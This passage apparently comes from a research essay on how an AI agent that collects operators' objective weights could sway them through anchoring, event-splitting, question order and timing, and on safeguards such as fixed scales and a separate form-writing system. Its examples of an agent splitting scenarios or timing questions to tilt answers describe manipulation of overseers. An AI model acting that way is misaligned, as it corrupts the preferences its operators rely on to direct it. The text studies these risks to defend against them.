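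Asking users to compare policies also gives the software a good deal of control. Zintgraf and colleagues had the software start by assuming that users care equally about every objective. This assumption helped at first but led to worse final choices if kept, so they removed it after the first few questions. They also showed users only policies that the system could achieve, partly because impossible ones might bias the answers. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proposes algorithms that find a nearly optimal policy from a modest number of comparisons. In one version, the user compares small sets of sample runs. The mathematics treats the user's weights as unknown but fixed, so it doesn't cover a user whose weights depend on which samples they see.

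Research on gambling choices suggests that such details matter. When people choose between gambles, splitting one possible event into several smaller ones can make a gamble that does well in that event more attractive. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, found in a preregistered online experiment with real payments that a first split raised the share choosing the favoured gamble by about 19.5 percentage points. Further splits added less, and in their model the position of the new events in the display also matters. A reservoir agent could present dry years as two scenarios, a dry spring and a dry summer, beside a single scenario for floods. That might make storing water look better without changing any forecast. However, the participants were choosing between gambles, not setting objective weights.

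The timing of a question can also affect the answer. Zintgraf and colleagues cite research showing that people's scores can vary with their mood, which may depend on the weather, and that comparisons are usually more stable over time. An agent that decides when to ask could wait until just after a fast delivery has gone well.

### Conversation and lasting change

All these experiments changed a form or a display. None had an AI system discuss priorities with the participants, so they can't show whether conversation moves objective weights further than a leading question does, or how long any shift lasts. Sun and colleagues collected their answers in one questionnaire that took about 17 minutes on average, so it is also unknown how long the anchoring effect lasts.

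How long a change in weights lasts matters because it helps separate two kinds of influence. If an operator enters a higher weight on speed only because the form started at 10, a better form will correct it. If the operator has come to care less about safety, the change will show up on every form and in the operator's other decisions. To tell these apart, experimenters could have people discuss a delivery plan with an AI system and then weight the objectives on a form that someone else prepared, immediately and again a month later. A comparison group would discuss something unrelated with the same system.

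### Safeguards in how weights are collected

Telling people about a bias is the simplest remedy, but results are mixed. It failed with nearly all the residents in Hämäläinen and Alaja's study. Pöyhönen found that learning about the method reduced biases, but the groups were small and Pöyhönen described the result as very preliminary. Showing people the range of outcomes for each objective has better support. Marttunen and colleagues cite von Nitzsch and Weber, as well as Fischer, as evidence that this makes people more sensitive to those ranges.

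Sun and colleagues tested a remedy that involves asking people from two opposite starting points. The combined weights mostly fell between the two sets, which they interpret as a reduction in bias. But the combined weights are a compromise calculated from the same answers, and there were no true weights to compare them with. The method also takes longer. With the 11 objectives of the Amsterdam study, it would need 19 judgements, compared with 10 for a single set of questions, and nobody knows whether it still helps with so many.

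Disagreement between formats can be useful. The operator who ranked care first put 0.33 on speed with one form and 0.47 with the other, and the robot's best run changes at 0.375, so the two answers support different runs. A compromise would hide this. It would be better to show the operator both runs and ask which one they meant. Pöyhönen similarly recommends that an analyst check for inconsistencies and ask people to explain them, but had no evidence yet that this works in real decisions. If the agent were the analyst, it would gain another chance to influence the answer.

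Designers could also correct the weights afterwards. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* obtained two sets of weights from each of a group of electric utility employees, one with headings and one without, and used a model to estimate the unbiased weights. In the model, people start from equal weights and adjust too little. This kind of correction may fail when an agent writes the form, because the agent could learn to use effects that the model leaves out.

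Collecting the weights before the operator has any contact with the agent prevents influence within that episode. But people need to know the range of outcomes to give meaningful weights, and the agent's menu is the obvious place to learn it. Fixed scales would help. Marttunen and colleagues distinguish scales that run from the worst to the best option on offer from scales that run from the worst to the best possible outcome. If the operator's form and the menu both used the second kind, adding a reckless run to the menu would not change any rating. Someone other than the agent would have to set the scales.

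A separate system could also prepare the summary and the form. None of the experiments described here tested this, or the early collection of weights, against an agent that gains from the answers, so the case for both rests on the causal analysis. A separate system would introduce its own biases, because it would still have to pick a starting number, an order and a level of detail. But there would be no particular reason to expect those biases to favour the agent, as long as the system was not rewarded for what operators chose and did not use the agent's list of policies and forecasts without checking it.
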